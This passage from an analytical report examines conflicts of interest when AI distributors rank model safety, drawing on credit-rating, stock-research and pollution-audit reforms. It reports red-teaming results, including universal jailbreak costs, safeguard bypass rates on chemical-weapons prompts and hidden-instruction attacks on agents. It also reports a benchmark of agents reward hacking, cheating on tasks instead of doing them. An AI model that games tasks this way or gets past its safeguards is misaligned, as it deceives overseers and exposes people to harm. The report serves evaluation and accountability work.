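These estimates reflect FAR.AI's own tools and a low-effort attacker. The three-quarters threshold can also exaggerate a difference. If the best attack on one model worked on 74% of requests and the best on another worked on 76%, the first model would appear to have withstood the attacks and the second to have failed. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the testers found hundreds of reliable attacks on the two weaker models and none on the others.

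FAR.AI calls the ranking independent but doesn't name its funders in the announcement. Its past donors include Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. FAR.AI also tested the safeguards of GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025. Neither link gives FAR.AI a financial stake in the result comparable to Microsoft's. Earlier testing may also have made OpenAI's later models safer, in which case OpenAI would deserve its better score.

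### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. It can therefore rank models differently from HarmBench even if both tests are perfectly accurate.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. A test like HarmBench would rank A as safer because A fails on 1% of prompts and B fails on 5%. An index that gave refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones would rank B higher, with a score of 95 to A's 89.3.

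Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, so any filters a developer runs there help the model's score. It tests open-weight models on its own computers without filters. Microsoft turns off its guardrails for HarmBench, so a developer that relies heavily on filters might do better on Artificial Analysis's index than on Microsoft's leaderboard.

Artificial Analysis earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, and has extensive ties to the industry. It developed the accompanying list of risks with Microsoft and NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and its own Nemotron models. More than 20 other organisations supported the work, including Cisco, Scale AI and Gray Swan. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and its industry partners identified the ones that concerned them most. The list includes malicious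 use of tools by AI agents, but Artificial Analysis has deferred testing for it to a later version.

Microsoft therefore helped shape the background to an index that a customer might use to check Microsoft. It didn't necessarily influence the scores, and other partners with different interests took part. But if all the partners overlooked the same risk, comparing the index with Microsoft's leaderboard would not reveal it.

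Two of the index's five parts are adapted from tests made by Meta or a company it partly owns. Meta created CyberSecEval, and it owns 49% of Scale AI, which created FORTRESS. Similarly, the cybersecurity index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September with IBM, NVIDIA and two smaller partners includes some tests from partners. IBM and NVIDIA both develop their own models.

### Gray Swan's hazard tracker

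Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day. The tracker has 78 model reports based on 17 benchmarks, which cover misuse by people and bad behaviour by AI agents. The company writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result.

Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that models from the two companies took the first seven places on a benchmark of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task instead of doing it properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

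Some neighbouring ranks are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaches the best Gemini 4 score. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but according to Faisal it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter helps oversee safety at OpenAI. He leads the board committee with the final say over releases of OpenAI's new models, as CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) explains. OpenAI's models took the first four places in a test that Gray Swan published.

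The result may still be correct. FAR.AI also found strong safeguards in an OpenAI model, using different tests. Gray Swan published results that favoured other companies too, including one in which Google's newest models were among the strongest against instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

NVIDIA's results are more reassuring. The company is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly against hidden instructions and was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November. A ranker trying to please its partners would probably have withheld both results. But a company can be strict with one partner and lenient with another, so NVIDIA's scores can't rule out bias towards OpenAI.

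Gray Swan may also be rating its own product. Its change log for 2 December lists a result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and the company has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models. If this version is its own, Gray Swan has the same conflict of interest as Microsoft does when it tests Phi.

Coverage is uneven too. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The missing tests may not have been run yet, but a reader who averaged each model's results would be comparing different sets of tests.

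The choice of benchmark also affects the headlines. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models fared worst, but the two worst models on reward hacking were not open-weight.

### How the rankings compare

No model appears in every ranking. The table therefore compares developers, using models of different ages, and includes the longer conversations from Cisco's study.

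| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI: estimated cost of a universal attack (higher is safer) | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 | Grok 4.5: $58 |
| Gray Swan: runs with reward hacking (lower is safer) | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| Cisco: failures in longer conversations (lower is safer) | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.2% | GPT-5.4: 24.7% | Gemini 3 Pro: 73.4% | Depends heavily on settings |

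Google's models rank behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in all three tests. OpenAI also did better than Google in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. For chemical weapons, attackers got past the safeguards in 1.4% of single attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If Microsoft also ranked OpenAI above Google, a critic could not attribute that ranking to Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, because organisations without those shares ranked them the same way.

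Comparing how Microsoft ranks OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test for bias, because Microsoft owns much more of OpenAI. But outside tests don't agree on an order to compare its ranking with. FAR.AI could not rank either developer above the other, Gray Swan put OpenAI first for reward hacking, and Cisco put Anthropic first for longer conversations. Microsoft's full ranking isn't public either, so people without access can't see which of the two it puts first.

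An outside ranking is also a poor check if it shares the distributor's bias. Suppose Microsoft slightly favored OpenAI because of its shares in the company, and Gray Swan did the same because of Kolter's role there. Their rankings would agree, and the agreement would look like confirmation. A critic would learn more by comparing Microsoft's ranking with one from an organization with different interests, much as S&P's ratings were a useful check on Moody's because S&P had different shareholders.

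### Why disagreement doesn't prove bias

Two unbiased tests of the same thing will often rank models differently by chance, because a few hundred prompts can't reliably separate close scores. If two models would fail on 5% and 6% of all possible harmful requests, two tests of 400 random prompts each would rank them in opposite orders about two times in five. On a leaderboard with several close scores, some differences in ranking between tests are almost certain.

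The tests in the table measure different things, which makes disagreement even more likely. A model might refuse every openly dangerous question but still cheat when it works as an agent. The developer may also have released a safer version between tests. Before suspecting a ranker of bias, a researcher would have to compare results for the same version of the model, tested with the same filters and reasoning settings.

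Rankings can even mislead everyone when no ranker favours anyone. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The simulation draws each score from a model's true abilities plus random noise. But the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than the average customer does, and developers gradually learn which investments raise their scores. The researchers then measure how far each benchmark overpromises:

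*gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark*

In this model, keeping the questions and their weights private narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Gray Swan also uses private questions.

The simulated leaderboards also keep each developer's best score so far, to imitate how companies report results, so random measurement error inflates the published scores. If a model's ability never changed and each measurement had a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score would on average be about 3 points too high after ten rounds. Dave and colleagues set the customers' needs by hand and use AI models to play some of the companies, so they present the results as hypotheses to test. The size of the effects can't be applied to real rankings, but keeping the best score can inflate results even when no one has a conflict of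 interest.

Evidence of bias would have to show that a distributor's rankings favor the models it profits from. A researcher could compare Microsoft's ranking with the average of several outside rankings and check whether the models Microsoft profits from rose the most places. If four of 12 models were from OpenAI, the probability of those four rising the most by chance alone would be 1 in 495.

That figure overstates the evidence. OpenAI trains its models in similar ways, so if HarmBench happens to suit one of them, it probably suits all four. The researcher in effect has one observation per developer. If the 12 models came from six developers, the chance that OpenAI would gain most by accident would be one in six. A single edition of the leaderboard could therefore hardly ever prove that Microsoft's shares in OpenAI had influenced it.

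Microsoft's choice of benchmark would be easier to test. A researcher could list, say, 20 safety benchmarks available in June 2025, run the models that Foundry then offered on each, and measure how far OpenAI's models came out ahead. If their lead was largest on HarmBench, a random choice would have had only a one in 20 chance of picking that benchmark. Microsoft may still have chosen it innocently, because it was well known. If HarmBench ranked in the middle of the 20, Microsoft would have good evidence that it hadn't chosen the test to help its partner.

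## Separating the rater from the seller

Outsiders can rarely prove from the scores alone that a distributor biased its ranking. Rules that separate ranking from selling avoid this problem because they apply whether or not anyone has proved bias. Financial regulators have written such rules for credit ratings and stock research, and they could adapt either set to AI.

### Four degrees of separation

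| Degree of separation | What the distributor would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Keep its ranking staff apart from sales, investment and model development, and pay them without regard to sales | The staff still work for a company that gains from the result |
| Recusal | Stop ranking its own models and those of developers it part-owns | It can still make everyone else's models look unsafe |
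| Outside body | Let someone else choose the models, tests and weights, and publish the results | The body may need the distributor's money and access |
| Ban on combining the roles | Publish no ranking of models it sells, and own no part of a company that does | Perhaps nobody produces a ranking |

If Microsoft set up an information barrier, the people who choose the benchmark would report to someone without a sales target for Foundry, and a compliance officer would sit in whenever they spoke to colleagues who manage the OpenAI investment. Banks also use barriers to hide facts, such as a planned merger, from their analysts. Microsoft can't hide its stake in OpenAI from its staff, so a barrier there could only protect the people who choose the benchmark from pressure.

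That may be enough, because the staff have little to gain personally. Suppose an evaluator owns $500,000 of shares in a distributor worth $4 trillion. If she biased the ranking in the company's favor and this added $4 billion to its value, her shares would gain about $500. A manager who controls her promotion has far more influence over her than the share price does.

The main difference between using an outside body and imposing a ban is that the distributor can reverse the first. Microsoft could end its contract with an outside body after an embarrassing result, but a ban would prevent it from taking back the ranking or buying the body. Such a ban would be narrower than the separation Khan proposed, and would put Microsoft in roughly the same position as US airlines after they gave up their reservation systems.

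### What the rules on credit ratings prohibit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the rating agencies registered with it to manage some conflicts of interest and avoid others altogether (SEC 2007). The details are in Rule 17g-5.

Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a rating agency may accept fees from the company that issues a bond if the agency discloses the conflict and enforces written policies for handling it. Paragraph (c)(2) forbids an agency to issue or maintain a rating if it "directly owns securities of, or has any other direct ownership interest in" the rated company, or if an analyst who worked on the rating or the person who approved it owns such securities.

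The paragraph applies to a holding of any size, even one the agency has disclosed. Because it covers maintaining a rating as well as issuing one, an agency that buys shares in a company it already rates must stop rating it. The only exception is for governments and their agencies.

Three more prohibitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) would matter to a distributor. A rating agency may not rate a company associated with it, which in practice includes its own subsidiaries. It may not rate a company at that company's request if the company supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. Nobody who helps determine ratings or rating methods may take part in sales or marketing, or be influenced by them. Small agencies can apply for an exemption from this last rule, but not from the ban on ownership.

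The rule tolerates issuers' fees, which did so much damage before 2008, but prohibits agencies from owning even a few shares in the issuers they rate. This is probably because an agency can sell its shares in a day, but most agencies could not survive without the fees. A distributor's shares are worth far more to it than its ranking, so Amazon, for example, would much sooner stop ranking Claude than sell its stake in Anthropic.

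The EU regulation on credit rating agencies goes further, because it also covers the agency's shareholders. The European Union (2024) sets these limits in its consolidated text:

| Ownership link | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agency owns any financial instrument of the rated company, directly or indirectly | No new rating |
| The agency and the rated company are linked by control | No new rating |
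| The rated company holds 10% or more of the agency | No new rating |
| A shareholder holds 10% or more of both | No new rating |
| A shareholder holds 5% or more of both | The agency must disclose the link |
| A shareholder holds 5% or more of one agency | It may not hold 5% or more of another |

The percentages refer to either capital or votes, and most holdings through diversified funds don't count. If one of the prohibited links arises after the agency has issued a rating, the agency must disclose the link immediately and assess whether to re-rate the company or withdraw the rating.

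Berkshire Hathaway's holdings show how the EU and American rules differ. In 2008 it owned about 20% of Moody's, 13% of American Express and 9% of Coca-Cola. Under the current EU limits, Moody's could not have issued a new rating of American Express and would have had to disclose the link to Coca-Cola. Rule 17g-5(c)(2) would have allowed both ratings without restriction, because Berkshire owned the shares and Moody's did not. The American rule therefore does not cover the kind of link that Kedia and colleagues associated with higher ratings.

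Both systems still apply to an owner that gives up its votes. The American rule covers securities of any kind, and the EU limits count capital as well as votes. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic would count, and so would Amazon's convertible notes. Under the EU limits, Scale AI could not issue a new ranking of Meta's models either, since Meta holds 49% of Scale AI's capital.

The American wording has another gap, because it covers only *direct* ownership. A distributor that held its shares through an investment subsidiary could argue that it owned none directly. A rule for AI rankings would do better to copy the EU's wording, "directly or indirectly".

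### Which models each distributor could no longer rank

These rules don't apply to AI rankings. If they did, a distributor would count as the rating agency and the developers as the rated companies. The table compares a ban on any holding, as in both sets of rules, with a looser ban that uses the EU's 10% threshold for shareholders.

| Distributor | Own models it could not rank | Excluded if any holding counts | Excluded if only 10% or more counts |
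|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi, MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and later share sales are unlikely to have taken its stake below 10%. Its stake in Anthropic is far smaller. Nolan (2026) reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, while 10% of Anthropic was worth about $110 billion at the offer price.

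The lists are probably incomplete. Microsoft put €15 million into Mistral in 2024, and if it still has that investment, it could not rank Mistral's models under a rule that sets no minimum investment. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX now owns xAI, so Google might have to leave Grok out of its rankings.

If distributors were barred from ranking models from any company they partly own, none of the three could rank Claude, because all of them own part of Anthropic. Only Google could still rank OpenAI's models. Amazon would have to leave them out, even though it has become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI clarify partnership terms as Amazon joins the fold*.

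If Microsoft left OpenAI and Anthropic off its leaderboard, it would still have plenty of models to rank, but not the ones most buyers want to compare. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI, Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the suppliers to Foundry. But the leaderboard would omit the two models that Artificial Analysis ranks highest for general ability on Azure.

A 10% threshold would keep more models in the ranking, but it would let a distributor hold 9.9% of Anthropic, worth about $109 billion at the offer price, and still rank Claude. A rule without a minimum would be too strict, since a €15 million stake can hardly influence a company of Microsoft's size. For companies this large, a limit on the stake's value would probably work better than a percentage.

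The limit on revenue from one customer would not yet affect Microsoft. The 11% share Bishop reported for OpenAI covers one quarter, but the American test uses a full financial year. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI was less than 9% of its total revenue, which had already reached $281.7 billion the year before. The test also applies only to ratings that the customer requested, and OpenAI is not known to have requested one from Microsoft.

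A distributor that recuses itself can still help a developer it part-owns, which is a more serious weakness than leaving models out of the ranking. Suppose Microsoft, which part-owns OpenAI, stops ranking OpenAI's models and switches to a harder benchmark on which every remaining model fails 30% of the time. Some buyers will read the 30% as a warning about those models and choose OpenAI's, which have no published failures. A rating agency that owned shares in one carmaker could likewise hurt that carmaker's competitors by grading them harshly, and Rule 17g-5 would not clearly prevent that.

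Distributors could fill the gaps by ranking one another's models. Google could test OpenAI's models for Microsoft, and Amazon could test Phi. But each would then have a reason to judge a competitor's products too harshly, and none of the three could test Claude.

### How separation worked in stock research

Investment banks employ analysts who publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. The same banks earn fees for helping those companies issue shares and arrange mergers. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, banks used favourable research to win that business. Regulators found emails in which Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's best-known internet analyst, dismissed companies whose shares he was publicly recommending.

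Ten banks settled with regulators in April 2003, and two more joined in 2004. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, puts the Global Research Settlement at $875 million, which is what the first ten banks paid in penalties and surrendered profits. They also paid $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, for a total of nearly $1.4 billion.

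The settlement put an information barrier between each bank's analysts and its investment bankers, and gave outsiders a limited role. Bankers could no longer decide which companies analysts covered or influence analysts' pay. Senior managers had to set the research budget without the bankers' input. Analysts could not help pitch for banking business, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to be present for many of their conversations with bankers. For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. An independent consultant chose those firms so that the bank couldn't pick the ones most likely to favor it.

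*Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) tracked analysts' recommendations over this period. Buy recommendations peaked at 74% of the total in mid-2000 and fell to 42% by June 2003, while sell recommendations rose from 2% to 17%. The settlement can't explain most of this change, which began almost three years earlier, when share prices were falling. The researchers attributed part of it to a separate rule, in force from 2002, that made every broker publish what percentage of its ratings were buy, hold and sell. Publishing these figures made a bank look bad if it recommended nearly every stock.

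In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) came closer to isolating the conflict of interest by comparing analysts whose banks had done business with a company to those whose banks had not. Before the reforms, analysts with a banking link were more likely to recommend the company's shares. Afterwards the difference disappeared, but the analysts with a link were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

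The reforms also had a drawback. Many banks replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one, and Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative overall. Positive recommendations became more informative because they were rarer, but neutral and negative ones became less so. The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of the settlement from those of the rules that other brokers had to follow from about the same time.

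If a barrier had the same effect at Microsoft, its staff would stop ranking OpenAI's models too high but might still avoid ranking one near the bottom. Microsoft could also borrow the rule on publishing percentages by publishing the average rank of models from developers it part-owns, both on its own leaderboard and on an outside test of the same models. A persistent gap between the two averages would not prove bias, but Microsoft would have to explain it.

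Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) studied stock recommendations from February 1996 to June 2003 and found that independent firms' buy recommendations earned almost 8 percentage points a year more than the banks'. The banks did better on hold and sell recommendations, by about 4.5 points. A plausible reason is that the banks' analysts had a strong incentive to be positive, so they issued hold and sell recommendations only when the evidence for them was strong.

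Critics of the settlement say it also reduced the supply of research. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, calls its requirements outdated and costly and expects research to become more available without them. This argument is sensible, because a bank that can't use research to win banking fees has less reason to cover a small company whose shares seldom trade. But stock exchanges had also switched to prices in cents in 2001, which reduced the trading income that paid for much research, so any loss of coverage is hard to attribute to the settlement.

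Microsoft charges nothing for its safety leaderboard, so the leaderboard may be more vulnerable to extra costs than stock research was. If a barrier between raters and sellers made it expensive or awkward to run, Microsoft could close it.

Regulators have largely replaced the settlement. In March 2010 a court removed or changed some of its terms, but the judge refused to let bankers and analysts talk more freely without a chaperone. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the commission agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining terms, subject to the court's approval. The banks had argued that they no longer needed special restrictions because comprehensive rules now existed (Ropes & Gray, 2025).

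The most important of those is Rule 2241, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, adopted in 2015. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, defends the SEC's decision in *Time to Move On*, calling the settlement an important response to misconduct but arguing that later changes in regulation made it unnecessary. Rule 2241 still limits bankers' influence over research at every brokerage firm, so the SEC's decision does not show that regulators think barriers fail.

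Rule 2241 is much more lenient about shareholdings than credit rating rules such as Rule 17g-5. A bank that owns 1% or more of a company's ordinary shares must disclose this in its research, but can still recommend the company. If AI regulators copied Rule 2241, Microsoft could rank OpenAI's models as long as it disclosed its stake on the leaderboard, whereas a copy of Rule 17g-5 would bar it from ranking them.

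### Giving the ranking to an outside body

An outside body could rank every model in the catalogue, including Claude and OpenAI's models, giving buyers rankings without the gaps that recusal leaves. It would need access to the models, people who know how to test them and a source of income.

Simple tests through ordinary access are cheap. Suppose the body sends 15,000 prompts to each of 100 models, enough to distinguish failure rates of 5.0% and 5.5%. If each answer has 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and developers charge $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $19,000 in total. Even if reasoning made them ten times as long, the total would be under $200,000. Paying skilled people to design attacks and check doubtful verdicts would cost far more.

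Microsoft can test models without its guardrails, however, and an outsider may need its permission to do the same. A distributor could also give early access to a friendly tester and refuse a strict one. Rule 17g-5 addresses a similar problem in credit ratings. When a bank hires an agency to rate a mortgage bond or a similar product, the agency must list the deal on a protected website, and the bank must give other registered agencies the same information at the same time. An agency that uses this access for ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, so it can't just collect confidential data.

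A distributor could accept the same duty and give qualified outsiders the same access as its own evaluators. But the American rule has produced few extra ratings, probably because agencies aren't paid for ratings that nobody ordered. Access alone would not create an independent AI ranking either.

Lack of expertise is less of an obstacle than it was when Microsoft launched its leaderboard. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis have since published their own safety rankings. Some of these organisations also work for developers, which the EU rules would partly restrict. Under those rules, a rating agency may not advise the companies it rates on their activities, and must publicly name any rated company that supplies more than 5% of its annual revenue.

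The hardest problem is funding, because a rating body that relies on one distributor for money could be as reluctant to offend it as the distributor's own staff. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Microsoft and Google, already grades AI models for safety under the name AILuminate. Spreading the cost among members makes MLCommons less dependent on any one of them, but the members share an interest in tests that most models pass.

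Under a limit like the one in Rule 17g-5, the rating body could not get 10% or more of its revenue from any customer whose models it ranked. If all customers paid equally, it would need at least 11. There are only three large distributors, so developers, business customers and governments would have to contribute as well.

The EU rules protect a rating agency's judgment even when the agency depends on the companies it rates. Fees must reflect actual costs and may not depend on the rating. At least a third of the board, and never fewer than two members, must be independent. These independent members serve a single term of up to five years, and the agency can dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance. The agency must also publish any proposed material change to its methods and invite comments for a month. A similar rule for AI rankings would make it harder to choose a convenient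 benchmark after seeing the scores.

Those protections would not stop a distributor from cancelling the whole arrangement. For five years, the first ten banks paid an average of about $8.7 million each a year for independent research. The banks' payments ended in 2009, when the five-year requirement expired, and the firms that had relied on them had to find other customers. A distributor could easily afford similar payments, but a ranking body would need a long contract, or a legal requirement that the distributor pay, to avoid losing its funding in the same way.

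Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States. Insurers pay for the damage when cars crash, so they gain from accurate ratings and have no reason to overrate a manufacturer's cars. In 2012, when most new cars did well in its existing tests, the institute added a harder one in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all from the luxury end of the market, only three earned a good or acceptable rating.

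Most leading models now do well on HarmBench, as new cars did on the older crash tests, but a distributor has little reason to switch to a harder test. Insurers that covered losses from AI systems would have a reason to pay for one if they sold enough of that insurance to make the testing worthwhile.

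## Independent audit of safety rankings

A distributor could also keep its own ranking and have an outsider check it. Buyers would still see every model in the catalogue, and nobody would have to build a new testing organisation. But an auditor that Microsoft chose and paid would have a reason to please it. The best evidence on how to avoid this conflict comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

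Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made many of its dirtier factories submit a yearly pollution audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Proper sampling at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably took no samples.

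Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator for two years. They left about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under the old rules and changed the rules for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
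- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

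| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. False reporting continued under the new rules, since 39% is still far more than 14%.

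The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

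Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for AI, where there are few experienced evaluators.

### Which parts of the reform can be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If a central fund paid the fee but factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If the regulator assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, the auditors couldn't afford to take the samples. Without back-checks, a factory could pay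 its auditor on the side with little risk of being noticed.

The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year after the other new rules. Reported pollution at the factories under those rules had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but its timing was not randomised, and something else could have changed that season.

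There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors began to report more accurately under the old rules after their clients there had recently had an unexpected back-check. Extra income alone cannot explain why auditors became more honest, since it would have helped them do better work at all their factories.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, and software now picks the auditor, but the state left out the back-checks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves, and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. The experiment never tested this version of the reform. A distributor could easily do the same by choosing auditors by lottery, which costs almost nothing, and skipping the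 expense of repeating their tests.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

In the United States, companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice from managers to independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of each firm's audits and can fine the firm or bar it from such audits. The Act called for inspections every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest. Three former heads of the SEC had also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

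The effect of inspecting auditors is hard to measure because inspections reached almost every American firm at about the same time. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux avoided this problem by comparing foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of which were not inspected because governments, including China's, had kept the inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, as would be expected if investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both found effects in the same direction as the back-checks in Gujarat.

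Inspections are much less effective if a firm knows which audits the inspectors will examine. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former staff of the oversight board and obtained its confidential inspection lists. KPMG employees then revised some of their past work before the inspectors saw it. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An auditor of a safety ranking should therefore keep secret which models it will retest, and should be wary of evaluators who hope to work for the companies they check.

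### The proposal to assign rating agencies to bonds

American lawmakers nearly changed who appoints credit rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker. It would have created a board, under the SEC, to choose which agency gave each new mortgage bond or similar product its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or sent more work to agencies with better records. Issuers would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice, but they could no longer have avoided a strict agency for the first rating.

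The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced this with a study. The act told the SEC to adopt an assignment system afterwards if the agency judged one necessary, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 without recommending any system. The commission held a public discussion in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system.

Opponents worried that a lottery would give business to weak agencies and that investors would mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement. The first worry is less serious for safety rankings because a second tester can quickly repeat an audit, so whoever assigned the auditors could soon stop using careless ones.

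### Standards for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that want to make outside testing of AI more rigorous. It published its main standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Dave and colleagues summarise the standard as covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes terms under which the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor.

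Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who have just left the company or are discussing a job there. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave the literally correct answer of no when assessing Anthropic before the November share offering, although one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The standard also does not explicitly ban control by a competitor of the company under test, which matters for distributors because they compete with most of the developers they rank.

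The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026 with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its more than 100 signatories said that leading AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them from inside. They also said that evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings, and that evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work and be free to publish after a time-limited check for sensitive material.

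Microsoft could not meet these terms as an evaluator of OpenAI, because it does so much business with OpenAI. But the ownership clause applies only when a developer owns the evaluator, whereas Microsoft owns shares in the developer. An evaluator that owned such shares and had no other business with the developer would not clearly break the clause.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants audits of whole companies. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 so that AI companies would no longer evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). He and more than 30 other researchers propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims, and that they also examine its security, its internal use of AI and how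 it makes safety decisions.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the first is a baseline for all frontier AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the first level as roughly today's practice, with limited testing and restricted access, and the fourth as strong enough to support a treaty. AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies. The insurer has a reason to want accurate audits. The employees' motives are harder to judge, though Brundage says they want more accountability.

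### What the law requires, and from whom

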